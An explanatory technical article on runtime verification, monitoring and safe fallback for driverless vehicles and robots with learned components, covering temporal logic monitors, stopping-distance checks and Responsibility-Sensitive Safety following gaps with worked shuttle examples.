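# Runtime verification and safe abstention in learned autonomous systems

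## What does it mean for an autonomous system to check itself while it runs?

Driverless cars, delivery robots and drones make many of their decisions using learned components, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than rules written by a programmer. Engineers can test such a component before release, but they cannot establish that it will work in every situation, so they add safeguards that act while the system runs. A runtime monitor observes the system and raises an alarm when a stated condition fails or is about to fail. When the condition is a formally written requirement, this is called runtime verification. Abstention means that the system declines to act on a learned component's output and instead stops, asks a person or hands over control.

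### From sensors to motion

Roboticists traditionally describe an autonomous machine as a chain of three steps: sense, plan and act. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots and vehicles, describes a longer chain for self-driving vehicles. It starts with cameras, radar, satellite positioning and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), and ends with steering, brakes and propulsion. Five software stages connect the two ends. Localization works out where the vehicle is, perception identifies what is around it, and prediction estimates where other road users will go next. Planning then chooses a path, and motion control turns it into steering and braking commands.

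Any of these stages can use a learned component. Most often it handles perception, where a network takes a camera image and returns a list of objects with their positions. Motion control more often relies on equations that engineers derived from the vehicle's physics. Some newer robots merge most of the chain into a vision-language-action model, a single network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. Such a model is harder to check because it may not expose the intermediate results, such as an object list or a planned path, that another program can inspect when the stages are separate.

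The chain is also a loop, because each movement changes what the sensors record next. An image classifier that mislabels a photograph in an album does no damage, but if the same classifier is connected to brakes, the physics of the machine can, as Feng and colleagues point out, amplify the error before anything corrects it.

The calculations from here on use the example of a driverless shuttle travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h). It brakes at 5 m/s². Its reaction time, from when an obstacle appears in the sensor data to when the brakes begin to work, is 0.3 s. It must keep 2 m of clearance from whatever is in front of it.

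### Why testing and proof before release fall short

The number of possible inputs is one obstacle. A one-megapixel colour camera records three values per pixel, each with 256 possible levels, so the number of distinct images it could produce has more than seven million digits. Nearly all of those images are meaningless noise, but nobody has a rule that separates the street scenes from the rest, so nobody can restrict a proof to them.

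A proof also needs a statement to prove. An engineer can write one for the shuttle's brakes, such as that deceleration on dry asphalt reaches 5 m/s² within a stated time. For perception, the statement would be that whenever a pedestrian is in the image, the output contains a pedestrian at the right place. But no one can define "a pedestrian" as a condition on pixel values, which is largely why the system needs a trained network. In *Making Embodied AI Reliable*, a research agenda from a programme at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference, Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026) find the same problem with both high-level goals and low-level data. A goal like "do not harm humans" is too ambiguous to formalize, while pixels and neural activations carry no meaning that a specification could refer to. They call end-to-end verification computationally intractable and recommend proving properties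 of a system's parts, under stated assumptions about the rest.

Testing needs no formal specification, only someone to judge the outcomes, but it samples. Suppose a robot completes n independent trials without a single failure. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of learned robotics, give the 95% upper bound on its true failure rate as

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After twenty trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 13.9% at 95% confidence, and after fifty it could be as high as 5.8%. At the same confidence level, showing that a system fails less than once in a million trips takes about three million trips without a failure. If the software or the sensors then change substantially, that evidence may no longer apply.

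The bound also assumes that the conditions of use match the conditions of the test. Often they do not, which is called distribution shift. Gao and colleagues report that OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model, completed 95.3% of the tasks in a standard benchmark with a single camera view, but 16.8% when testers altered the camera's viewpoint. The usual way of developing a network hides this weakness. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021) explain in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* that developers split one large dataset into a training part and a test part, so the test scores measure performance on data of the same kind. Distribution shift is probably the best argument for checking at run time, because more tests of the same kind do not address it.

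The UN regulation on automated driving still requires simulation, track tests and real-world trials, as well as continuous monitoring and reporting once vehicles are in service (UN News, 2026). In this monitoring, the manufacturer reviews how its vehicles perform over time. That can improve the next version, but stopping a shuttle that is about to hit someone requires a check that runs on board, within fractions of a second.

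### Observing, deciding, responding

An on-board monitor runs in a loop. On each pass, it reads the new entries in the trace (the time-stamped record of the system's signals and events), checks whether a condition still holds, and triggers a response if the condition has failed.

Each of these steps must be specified precisely, or the monitor can only give a warning. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of what it takes to deploy learned robots, lists what designers should specify for every monitored condition: the assumption at stake, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has the authority to resolve the event. For the shuttle, one assumption might be that camera images are fresh. The signal would be the timestamp on each frame, and the threshold an age of 0.1 s. The response would be to start braking gently at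 once, and a remote operator would have to confirm before the shuttle sped up again.

The deadline matters as much as the threshold, because detection and response must both finish before the hazard becomes unrecoverable, and a more thorough diagnosis takes longer. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) notes that the time spent on diagnosis may bring about the collision that the diagnosis was meant to prevent. *WAtcher* (2026) presents a monitor for robot arms that scores a proposed action before the arm carries it out, using predicted images of what the action would lead to. With only the current camera views, the monitor reached a balanced accuracy of 80.2% on actions proposed by the robot's own control network (balanced accuracy averages over the classes, so that the more common one does not dominate). Adding predicted images raised this to 85.3% and took 29 milliseconds per candidate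 action. A slower prediction model reached 87.2% but took 640 milliseconds. That might be acceptable for an arm sorting parcels, but it is more than twice the shuttle's whole reaction time of 300 milliseconds.

A system that checks a proposed action can do more than allow or block it. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a review by the chief executive of the company STATE16, distinguishes five decisions: authorize the action, modify it, block it, switch to a fallback, or escalate to a person.

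Surveys from 2026 tend to classify run-time safety mechanisms in similar ways. Gao and colleagues divide them into monitoring, action filtering, and recovery or human takeover. Monitoring detects that an assumption has broken or that a failure is developing. Action filtering decides whether each command may reach the motors, whether or not an alarm has sounded. Recovery and takeover apply when the system cannot continue as planned. The division is useful mainly because it shows where a problem can be left with no component responsible for handling it. An alarm prevents nothing if no component is authorized to act on it, and if a filter rejects every available command, the system still has to deal with a moving vehicle.

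### Three questions for a monitor

Monitors differ in what they check, and much confusion comes from treating an answer to one question as an answer to another.

A monitor can check whether the system is keeping a written rule. If the rule is that a shuttle must not move while a door is open, the monitor needs two signals, door state and wheel speed, and its verdict is exact as long as those signals are right. Rules about order and timing, such as one requiring a door to stay shut for two seconds before departure, call for temporal logic, a notation for statements about when things happen.

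A monitor can check whether the next action is physically safe by applying the physics of motion to the system's speed, braking power and distance to the nearest obstacle. A safety filter builds on this kind of check. It passes proposed commands that keep the system safe and changes or replaces any that would not.

One check is whether the learned component is competent in the current conditions. At dusk, in heavy rain, the shuttle's perception network may report an empty road when someone is standing on it. The other two checks can miss this error because both may treat the empty road as a fact. The correct answer isn't available at run time, so a monitor can only gather indirect evidence, such as an image that looks unlike the training data or a disagreement between the camera and the lidar. The network's own confidence is a poor guide because, as Rahman and colleagues note, networks often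 give wrong answers with high confidence on data that differ from their training data.

In an example from Or, a warehouse robot is told to drive to a pallet. The aisle appears clearer than it is because the robot's map is out of date or another pallet blocks its view. The planner proposes a shortcut. A check on the instruction finds nothing wrong, because driving to a pallet is a harmless request. The low-level controller accepts the speed command because it treats the map as valid. At 1.2 m/s the robot needs 0.95 m to stop with its safety margin, but it can rely on only 0.8 m of clearance. Or calls this a silent failure because the system keeps running, confidence stays high, and no component reports a fault. The system lacked a check on whether its picture of the world was good enough to act on.

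Or's table lists seven checks, with separate entries for matters such as whether investigators can later reconstruct the decision. This section uses three broader groups to show how the checks depend on each other. When perception supplies the obstacle distances, the physical check can be no more accurate than the perception. The physical check, which has the strongest methods, therefore depends on the competence question, which has the weakest.

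### False alarms and missed failures

A monitor can raise an alarm when there is no failure, which is a false alarm, or raise no alarm when there is one, which is a missed failure. Many monitors compute a risk score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Some harmless scenes look strange and some dangerous ones look ordinary, so their scores overlap, and any threshold will produce false alarms, missed failures, or both.

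Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the shuttle's perception fails in 10 of 10,000 scenes. With a high threshold, the monitor catches 8 of the 10 failures and raises false alarms in 1% of the 9,990 good scenes, or about 100. The operator wants to miss fewer failures and lowers the threshold. The monitor now catches 9 failures but raises false alarms in 3% of the good scenes, or about 300, so catching one more failure adds about 200 false alarms. Because failures are rare, false alarms outnumber true ones at either setting, and a monitor that is right about 97% of good scenes can still be a nuisance to everyone on board. Reducing both missed failures and false alarms requires a signal that separates good scenes from bad ones more cleanly.

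These errors can be hard to count. If the shuttle brakes on an alarm and nothing happens, the alarm may have been false, or the braking may have prevented an accident. Gao and colleagues point this out and ask for independent evidence of whether a failure was under way. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) warns that over-cautious monitors cause frequent false stops, and recommends reporting the safety gain together with task success, delay, frequency of intervention and success in recovery. That seems right, because a monitor that stopped the shuttle permanently would miss no failures, but the shuttle would never complete a trip.

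### Where the system may operate, and what it does when it cannot

Most of the remaining vocabulary comes from road vehicles, for which the engineering body SAE International maintains a standard taxonomy. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it was designed for. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) summarizes the draft UN rules, under which a manufacturer must describe the domain's geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting, and other expected road users. The shuttle's domain might be a fixed route on a campus, in daylight, without snow.

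The domain defines what the system has to handle alone. According to a text on driver assistance published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, only an automated driving system is by definition capable of managing all the situations reasonably expected within its domain without further input from a driver. The system should therefore also notice when it has left the domain or is about to. Snow on the road is fairly easy to define and detect, but "lighting in which the pedestrian detector works" is not. A shuttle can be inside its written domain and still meet a scene that its perception network cannot handle, so checking the domain does not replace checking competence.

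A system's fallback is whatever it does after it abstains or an alarm sounds. An automated vehicle's fallback must end in a minimal risk condition, a stable state for when the vehicle cannot continue. Under a proposal for UN guidance, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle should end up fully stopped with the parking brake on, perhaps with hazard lights. The proposal leaves open whether it stops in the lane, on the shoulder, beyond the next motorway exit, or at the nearest parking spot.

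Those places are not equally safe, and for other machines stopping may be the wrong choice. A legged robot that freezes in mid-stride can fall over. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* gives the further examples of robots that are supporting a person or holding something hot, for which the minimal risk condition may be a controlled retreat or setting the load down. The survey also treats well-judged deferral as a capability in its own right, and notes that too little deferral turns uncertainty into physical risk, while too much leaves a machine that seldom finishes its work. A rule for abstaining therefore has to weigh the danger of acting against the danger and unfinished work that would result from whatever the machine did instead.

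## How does a monitor decide whether a written requirement is being broken?

Of the three questions a monitor can answer, whether the system is keeping a written rule has the most exact answer, and software can do most of the work. An engineer writes the requirement as a formula, and a compiler turns the formula into a monitor, usually a machine with a handful of states. While the shuttle drives, the monitor reads the trace one entry at a time and outputs a verdict after each. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011) contrasts this with model checking, which examines every possible execution before the system is used and so needs a complete model of it. A monitor examines only the current execution, so it works on systems that nobody can model in full, including most systems with learned components, but its verdict applies only to that execution.

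### Writing the rule as a formula

Ordinary logic can express "the door is shut" but not "the door stays shut until the shuttle stops". Linear temporal logic, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, adds the missing notion of time. It treats an execution as an endless sequence of steps, with a list of the basic statements that are true at each one. Besides "and", "or" and "not", it has operators that refer to later steps:

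- X p: p holds at the next step.
- p U q ("p until q"): q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that.
- F p: p holds now or at some later step.
- G p: p holds now and at every later step.

Suppose the shuttle must not move until its brakes have passed a self-test. The formula is (not move) U passed.

### Three verdicts

The logic defines whether a rule is true of an infinite sequence, but a monitor has seen only the beginning of one. Bauer and colleagues therefore consider every way the sequence could continue. The verdict is "satisfied" if the rule is true on every continuation, "violated" if it is false on every continuation, and "not yet known" otherwise.

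If the shuttle moves before the test passes, the self-test rule is violated, and nothing later can change that. If the test passes first, the rule is permanently satisfied. Until one of these happens, the outcome is undecided, and a monitor with only two verdicts would have to wrongly report success or failure.

The compiler makes two automata (machines with finitely many states that accept or reject endless sequences), one for the rule and one for its opposite. It marks a state as dead if no continuation from it would be accepted. At run time, both automata advance with each entry in the trace. The verdict is "violated" when the rule's automaton can only be in dead states, and "satisfied" when the same is true of the opposite's automaton. To produce the final monitor, the compiler merges the two automata and removes redundant states, which leaves three states for the self-test rule, one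 per verdict.

This construction gives each verdict at the earliest step the logic permits. In the worst case, the monitor's size grows as a double exponential of the formula's length. But when Bauer and colleagues compiled 54 formulas from a public collection of real specifications, the number of states stayed in the same range as the formula's length.

Some tools use formula progression instead of automata, rewriting the formula after each step into whatever remains to be fulfilled. The self-test rule stays the same after an idle step, becomes "true" after a passed test, and becomes "false" after a premature movement. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) formalizes this technique and proves that it yields the correct three-valued verdicts.

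### Rules that no finite trace can settle

The rule "the shuttle keeps returning to its charger forever" is written G F charge. No finite trace can settle whether the shuttle will keep returning, so the monitor outputs "not yet known" at every step. A rule is monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some continuation would lead to a final verdict. Bauer and colleagues started with 97 usable formulas from the public collection, and 43 produced a monitor that could never reach a verdict.

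One common kind of requirement cannot be violated by any finite trace. An example is "Whenever someone presses the stop button, the shuttle eventually stops." However long the monitor has waited, the shuttle could still stop later. If the requirement gives the shuttle five seconds to stop, the monitor can report a violation once that time has passed. Requirements of this kind therefore need deadlines if a monitor is to check them at run time.

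Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes, classifies several formulas that show the range of cases:

| Formula | Meaning | Can be finally violated | Can be finally satisfied | Monitorable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G p | p always holds | yes | no | yes |
| F p | p holds at some point | no | yes | yes |
| F p or G r | p holds at some point, or r always holds | no | yes | yes |
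| G F p | p holds again and again, without end | no | no | no |
| X p or G F p | p holds at the next step, or again and again | no | yes | no |

G p is a safety property, which means that every violation shows up after finitely many steps. F p is a co-safety property, which means that every satisfaction shows up after finitely many steps. All safety and co-safety properties are monitorable.

The formula "F p or G r" belongs to neither kind, and it shows why an absence of alarms can mislead. If p never occurs, the rule is true when r always holds and false when r fails even once, but the monitor outputs "not yet known" forever in both cases. For a safety property, by contrast, an endless run of "not yet known" means that the rule held.

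Monitorability may also be too strict a test of whether a monitor is worth building. The formula "X p or G F p" (p holds at the next step or infinitely often) fails the test because no verdict is possible once p is absent at the next step. But if p is present at that step, the monitor can report success immediately. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) defines a weaker standard, which requires that a verdict still be possible after at least one beginning of a run, and this formula meets it.

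### What a monitor can enforce by stopping the system

Detecting a violation is easier than preventing one. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider showed that a mechanism can enforce only safety properties if it works by observing a program's steps and terminating the program when the next step would break a rule.

A monitor that enforces rules by stopping a program can use only the steps of the current execution so far, not future steps or other possible executions. If those steps break a rule, the monitor must reject the execution even if a later step might put things right, because the program might end before that step. It must also make any rejection after a finite number of steps. Rules that fit these conditions are safety properties. For example, a monitor could keep a shuttle from moving with its door open by refusing the drive command, but it could not make the shuttle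 deliver its passengers by stopping it.

Even some safety properties are out of reach. Schneider's example is a rule that no user may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. The mechanism can halt the program, but it cannot halt time. In 2012, Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, made this precise by separating actions that a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. They compare two rules:

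- After a failure, nobody may log in for three time units. A mechanism can enforce this by refusing logins.
- Every request must lead to a delivery within three time units. The mechanism has to allow the request and the next three ticks, since the delivery might still come. The fourth tick then breaks the rule, and nothing can block it.

A rule that the shuttle must slow down within two seconds has the same form as the delivery rule. The system can't stop the clock, but it can control when it brakes, so designers can enforce a stricter rule that implies the original. Suppose the shuttle is travelling at 8 m/s and must be below 3 m/s within 2 s. Braking at 5 m/s² takes 1 s, and the reaction time adds 0.3 s, so a monitor with authority over the brakes must command them within the first 0.7 s. As Schneider notes, stricter rules may also forbid acceptable behaviour. If a designer moves the limit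 to 0.4 s to allow for wet roads, the monitor will sometimes brake a shuttle that would have met the deadline anyway.

### Measuring the margin

The basic statements so far have been true or false, but a vehicle's signals are mostly numbers. Signal temporal logic therefore makes each basic statement an inequality and attaches a time interval to each temporal operator. For example, F[0,2] means "at some time within the next 2 s". *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) uses this logic and its robustness value, a number that is positive when the rule holds and negative when it fails, and whose size shows by how much.

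The standard rules for computing it are short:

- For an inequality written as h ≥ 0, the value is h itself.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest value in its time interval, and "eventually" takes the largest.

"If A, then B" means "not A, or B", so its value is the larger of minus A's value and B's value.

Take the requirement "whenever a person is within 15 m, speed falls below 3 m/s within 2 s". With d for distance and v for speed, the formula is

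G (d ≤ 15 → F[0,2] (v < 3)).

At time 0 a person is 14 m away. The distance condition holds with a value of 15 − 14 = 1, so the shuttle now has two seconds to slow down. The monitor receives one speed reading per second:

| Time | Speed (m/s) | 3 − v | Largest value so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 8 | −5 | −5 | not yet known |
| 1 s | 5 | −2 | −2 | not yet known |
| 2 s | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | satisfied by 0.5 |
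| 2 s, if braking is weaker | 3.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | violated by 0.4 |

The "if" adds one more comparison. In the successful run, the larger of −1 and 0.5 is 0.5, and in the failed run, the larger of −1 and −0.4 is −0.4. At 1 s, the monitor can already tell that the final value must lie between −1 and 3, because the last reading could be any speed from zero up. The final value could therefore still be positive or negative.

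The "satisfied" verdict at 2 s covers only the obligation that began at time 0. The whole rule starts with "always", so each later moment with a person in range begins a new two-second obligation. The monitor can therefore report that the whole rule is violated, but it can report that the rule is satisfied only if the rule covers a limited period, such as a trip of fixed length.

Robustness values also need care because they compare unlike quantities, in this case metres and metres per second. If the person in the failed run had stood at 14.8 m, the result would have been the larger of −0.2 and −0.4, which is −0.2. The violation would look half as bad, even though the shuttle would have missed the same deadline at the same speed. Designers can reduce this effect by first dividing each quantity by a typical range.

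### Predicting a violation

A monitor reports "violated by 0.4" after the deadline has passed. Predictive monitors are meant to warn earlier by estimating how the trace will continue.

Lindemann and colleagues train a neural network on past runs to forecast the next states, then compute the robustness value of the forecast. Since the forecast may be too optimistic, they subtract a safety margin from this value. They use conformal prediction to set the margin from the network's errors on other recorded runs. If the result is positive, the rule will hold with a chosen probability, such as 95%. For the shuttle at 1 s, a forecast of 2.5 m/s gives a predicted robustness of 0.5, so the monitor would clear the manoeuvre with a margin of 0.3 but not with a margin of 0.7.

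They tested the method on a simulated F-16 fighter aircraft that had to stay above 750 m for the next two seconds. They used 1,520 flights to train the network and 5,680 to set the margin. In 100 test flights, the monitor never cleared a flight that then broke the rule. In a driving simulator, with only 200 runs to set the margin, the monitor wrongly cleared one run in 100 for one lane-keeping controller and none for another. These figures count only missed failures, not safe runs the monitor declined to clear.

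A variant puts a margin around each forecast state and then takes the worst case. It was more cautious on the F-16, but it can show which part of a rule is in danger of being broken. Both versions assume that the runs in use resemble the recorded ones. A later paper, *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023), addresses cases where they do not.

Another approach is to use a learned model of the system. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) uses hidden Markov models, which describe a system as a set of states with probabilities of moving from one to another. The monitor cannot observe the current state directly. In the paper's main example, an aircraft is landing while vehicles cross the runway, and the monitor receives only the vehicles' perceived positions. It uses these to compute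 the risk, which is the probability that the rule will be broken within a set number of steps, and raises an alarm when the risk passes a threshold.

Probabilities learned from few examples can be badly wrong, so Skurka and colleagues learn an interval for each one. If the system visits a state N times and moves on to a certain next state k times, each end b of the interval becomes

(n × b + k) / (n + N),

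where n is the weight given to earlier knowledge. When the new data contradict the old interval, the method uses a smaller n.

Suppose a state led to danger in 1 of 10 visits. A plain estimate puts the probability at 0.10. With a starting interval of 0.01 to 0.99 and a weight of 10, the formula gives an interval of 0.055 to 0.545. If the state had led to danger in 100 of 1,000 visits, the interval would be 0.099 to 0.109. The monitor reports the highest risk the intervals allow, so its estimate is cautious when data are scarce and close to the plain estimate when they are plentiful.

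Skurka and colleagues compared their monitors with an ideal one computed from the true probabilities. The benchmarks were versions of the runway scenario, a scenario with two robots, and the board game snakes and ladders. The interval monitors missed fewer failures than the ideal monitor at every alarm threshold, except on a simplified version of the board game, and their false-alarm rates stayed close to the ideal. On one version of the robot scenario, a model with plain probabilities underestimated the risk on almost half the traces, though usually only slightly. The underestimates were large on a benchmark the team built around rarely visited states. Two monitors that learned risk directly from data, without a model, did much worse, but one of them was designed for systems without random behaviour, so its poor result is weak evidence against model-free monitors.

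An interval monitor was fast enough on a robot model with 2,161 states, taking 20 milliseconds per estimate, against 1.8 milliseconds for plain probabilities. But with 10,760 states, every method's estimates were far from the ideal, and the run on the largest model, with 21,520 states, did not finish within 12 hours. The proof that the intervals converge on the true probabilities also assumes that the learner starts with the correct list of states. Engineers can write such a list for a board game, but probably not for a busy street, so the results support this method mainly for small, well-understood parts of a system.

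### R2U2, Copilot and ModelPlex

Several tools implement these ideas in software that can run on a vehicle. One of them, R2U2, began at NASA's Ames Research Center and checks an aircraft's sensor and software signals against temporal-logic formulas with time limits. It can run as a program or on a reconfigurable chip beside the flight computer, and it reads the signals without changing the flight software. It can also feed its verdicts into a probabilistic model that estimates which component has failed.

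Copilot, developed by NASA and outside partners, is a language for writing monitors. The engineer describes conditions on streams of values, such as successive speed readings, and Copilot translates these conditions into C code that uses a fixed amount of memory. When a condition becomes true, the code calls a function the engineer has supplied, which might log the event or start a fallback.

Engineers can sometimes prove that a controller is safe, but the proof applies to a mathematical model of the vehicle, and the real vehicle may behave differently. ModelPlex, a method published by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer in 2016, derives an arithmetic test from the model and applies it to successive sensor readings. If the readings pass, the motion fits the model and the proof still applies.

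For example, in a model of the shuttle, full braking might slow it by at least 5 m/s every second. Over 0.1 s, the speed should then fall from 10 m/s to 9.5 m/s or less. A reading of 9.8 m/s means that the brakes are achieving only 2 m/s², perhaps because of ice. The proof then no longer covers the shuttle, and a fallback can begin before it hits anything or breaks a traffic rule.

### Missing signals and badly written rules

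Even a correctly built monitor can detect only faults that affect its inputs. Bollig describes a system that emits the same signal at every step, whether or not an internal fault has occurred. No monitor can detect that fault, because the faulty and healthy traces are identical. In another of Bollig's examples, a fault always causes a visible change eventually, but the delay has no upper limit. A fault in a shuttle's brake circuit, for instance, could stay hidden through a long stretch without braking.

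The robustness value can be misleading when perception is wrong. If the perception network misses the person at 14 m and reports the nearest person at 40 m, the distance condition has a value of 15 − 40 = −25. The rule then counts as satisfied by at least 25, far more than the 0.5 for the shuttle that slowed down properly.

A rule can also fail to capture what its author meant. Schneider gives the example of a policy that no program may send messages after reading a file. The formal version works only if its definition of "send" covers every way of sending a message, and some of these may lie deep inside the system. The shuttle's speed rule requires the speed to fall below 3 m/s at some time in every two-second window, so a shuttle that slowed to 2.9 m/s every two seconds and sped up in between would never violate it. Lindemann and colleagues avoid this problem in a lane-keeping rule by requiring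 a car that has strayed to return within five seconds and not stray again for another five.

The rule has a more serious gap. If someone steps out 6 m ahead of a shuttle travelling at 8 m/s, the shuttle will reach them in 0.75 s without braking. The rule allows 2 s to slow down, so the monitor's verdict is still "not yet known" at the moment of impact. Closing this gap requires a rule that relates the shuttle's speed to its stopping distance.

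## Which physical and geometric limits can be checked before the system acts?

Elementary mechanics is enough to relate the shuttle's speed to its stopping distance. Checks like this need only measurements and a few assumed limits, not a model of how the learned components work. Most of the difficulty is in choosing those limits.

### Stopping distance

A vehicle travelling at speed v covers vρ metres during its reaction time ρ, before the brakes work. If it then slows at a constant rate b, it stops after v/b seconds. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so braking adds v²/(2b) metres. The stopping distance is

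vρ + v²/(2b).

At 10 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.3 s and braking of 5 m/s², the shuttle needs 3 + 10 = 13 m to stop, or 15 m with its 2 m of clearance. If a wet road halves the braking rate to 2.5 m/s², the braking distance doubles to 20 m and the total with clearance rises to 25 m.

Before the system acts, a checker applies the formula to the state that a proposed command would lead to. Suppose the shuttle has 16 m of clear road and issues a new command every 0.1 s. Holding its speed would use 1 m and leave exactly the 15 m it needs. Accelerating at 1 m/s² would leave just under 15 m, but the shuttle would need 15.2 m at the slightly higher speed, so that command fails the check.

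The same equation gives the highest safe speed for a given clear distance. With 6 m of clear road, the shuttle may travel at 5 m/s. At 8 m/s it needs 10.8 m to stop, so it would hit a person who stepped out 6 m ahead at about 5.3 m/s, even if it braked perfectly. To prevent this accident, the check must treat the edge of what the shuttle's sensors can see as a possible obstacle, so that the shuttle slows before the person appears.

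The inputs are the vehicle's speed, the distance to the nearest obstacle and the braking rate. The result depends most on the braking rate, which nobody can measure without braking. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, list causes of unexpectedly weak braking that include overheated or wet brakes, worn tyres, ice under one wheel track, and bends, where steering uses up part of the tyres' grip. They suggest that a vehicle could brake occasionally to measure how well its brakes work. On a 10% descent, gravity also takes about 1 m/s² from the shuttle's braking, which increases the 15 m to 17.5 m.

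### Following another vehicle

Behind a moving car, a gap equal to the full stopping distance is more than the shuttle needs, because the car ahead also takes some distance to stop. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, takes this into account. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, give the minimum gap as

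d = v_r ρ + ½ a_accel ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_accel)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max),

or zero if the result is negative. The values below come from Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for an open software library that implements the rules. The two speeds are the shuttle's.

- v_r is the speed of the rear vehicle: 10 m/s.
- v_f is the speed of the front vehicle: 10 m/s.
- ρ is the rear vehicle's response time: 1 s.
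- a_accel is the most the rear vehicle might accelerate during that time: 3.5 m/s².
- b_min is the braking that the rear vehicle is sure to achieve afterwards: 4 m/s².
- b_max is the hardest braking expected of the front vehicle: 8 m/s².

The gap is then 10 + 1.75 + 22.8 − 6.25 = 28.3 m. The assumption that the rear vehicle might be accelerating when the front one brakes adds 12 m of this. With the shuttle's own response time of 0.3 s, the gap falls to 12.2 m.

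Once the distance falls below d, the rear vehicle may still accelerate by up to a_accel for ρ seconds, and must then brake by at least b_min until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. After stopping, it may not set off while the gap is too small. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a vehicle following this rule never hits the one in front, because every dangerous episode begins at a distance just large enough for the response and ends either in a safe state or at a standstill. In traffic, the vehicle calculates the limit for each neighbour separately and obeys the strictest. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a program for proving theorems about moving systems, to confirm that the rule prevents collisions along the lane.

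The original formula compares only where the two vehicles stop, which is enough when the front vehicle brakes harder. Koopman and colleagues noticed that a rear vehicle with better brakes can stop behind the front one in the calculation, even after passing through it on the way. Althoff and Lösch plot such a case in *Can Automated Road Vehicles Harmonize with Traffic Flow*. A car doing 30 m/s, with a 1 s delay and braking of 10 m/s², follows 20 m behind one doing 20 m/s that brakes at only 3 m/s². Leaving out acceleration, the formula requires a distance of 8.3 m, yet the cars collide after about 1.8 s. Koopman and colleagues fix this by also computing the distance for the moment when the two speeds are equal, and requiring the larger of the two distances.

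### Are worst-case assumptions too timid for traffic?

Intel notes that modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s², so its b_max of 8 m/s² is not a true worst case. At 25 m/s (90 km/h), Intel's parameters give a gap of 89 m, which grows to 102 m if b_max is raised to 12. If the front car might brake infinitely hard, the last term vanishes and the gap becomes 128 m, the same as for a stationary car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that normal traffic cannot flow on that assumption. They also note that a car surrounded by others on a motorway has no action that guarantees safety from all of them, so a vehicle that required such a guarantee could not drive on public roads.

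For two vehicles at 25 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 s, Koopman and colleagues compute following gaps from 1.4 m to 727 m, depending on how well each can brake. The longest applies when the follower is on ice and the leader has excellent grip. A vehicle that always kept 727 m would avoid this hazard but would be useless on a dry summer road. Parked cars raise the same problem, since a vehicle that assumed a child was about to run out from behind each one would barely move.

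Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that the parameters should describe reasonable behaviour, not everything that is physically possible. They model their rules on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to guard against the foreseeable mistakes of others, and they want regulators to set the numbers. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) calls RSS's distinction between assertive and aggressive driving "fundamentally social", because it depends on what a particular society accepts. For example, on a residential street, RSS gives a standing person priority and allows for a sudden step of 50 cm in any direction. Beside a road where cars have priority, a vehicle may assume that someone on the pavement will stay there. If that person steps out too close for the vehicle to stop, it hits them but is not responsible under the rules.

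IEEE 2846 sets out a minimum list of reasonable assumptions about other road users that developers must consider. The IEEE working group's *Overview of P2846* (2022), which describes the project that led to the standard, includes the question of whether a driver would expect a pedestrian to jump sideways into the road at any moment. According to the working group, the standard does not cover errors in perception or prediction. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) used the standard's method to turn observed driving into numerical limits on motion.

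This reply explains who should choose the numbers, but it also weakens the guarantee. The proof now shows that the vehicle will not cause a collision while others behave within the agreed limits, not that nobody will get hurt. One agreed set of numbers may not be enough. *VLM-CASE* (2026) cites calibration studies in which values matched to average human driving were too lax for bad conditions and too strict for good ones. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain into many small regions, such as dry and flat or icy and steep, and proving safety separately for each. If a ball rolled into the street, for instance, the vehicle would switch to a region with a very low speed limit. Each proof holds as long as the vehicle has picked the right region, so safety still depends on that uncertain choice.

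Althoff and Lösch used recordings of about 8,500 vehicles on a boulevard and a motorway in the United States to test the objection that safe automated vehicles would be too cautious. For drivers with a 2 s reaction time, 52% of the recorded gaps on the boulevard and 61% on the motorway would have been unsafe. For automated vehicles driving identically but reacting in 0.3 s, the figures were 3% and 1%. Just after another vehicle had cut in, 11% to 14% of gaps were unsafe even for the automated vehicles. Althoff and Lösch conclude that safe automated vehicles would fit into existing traffic.

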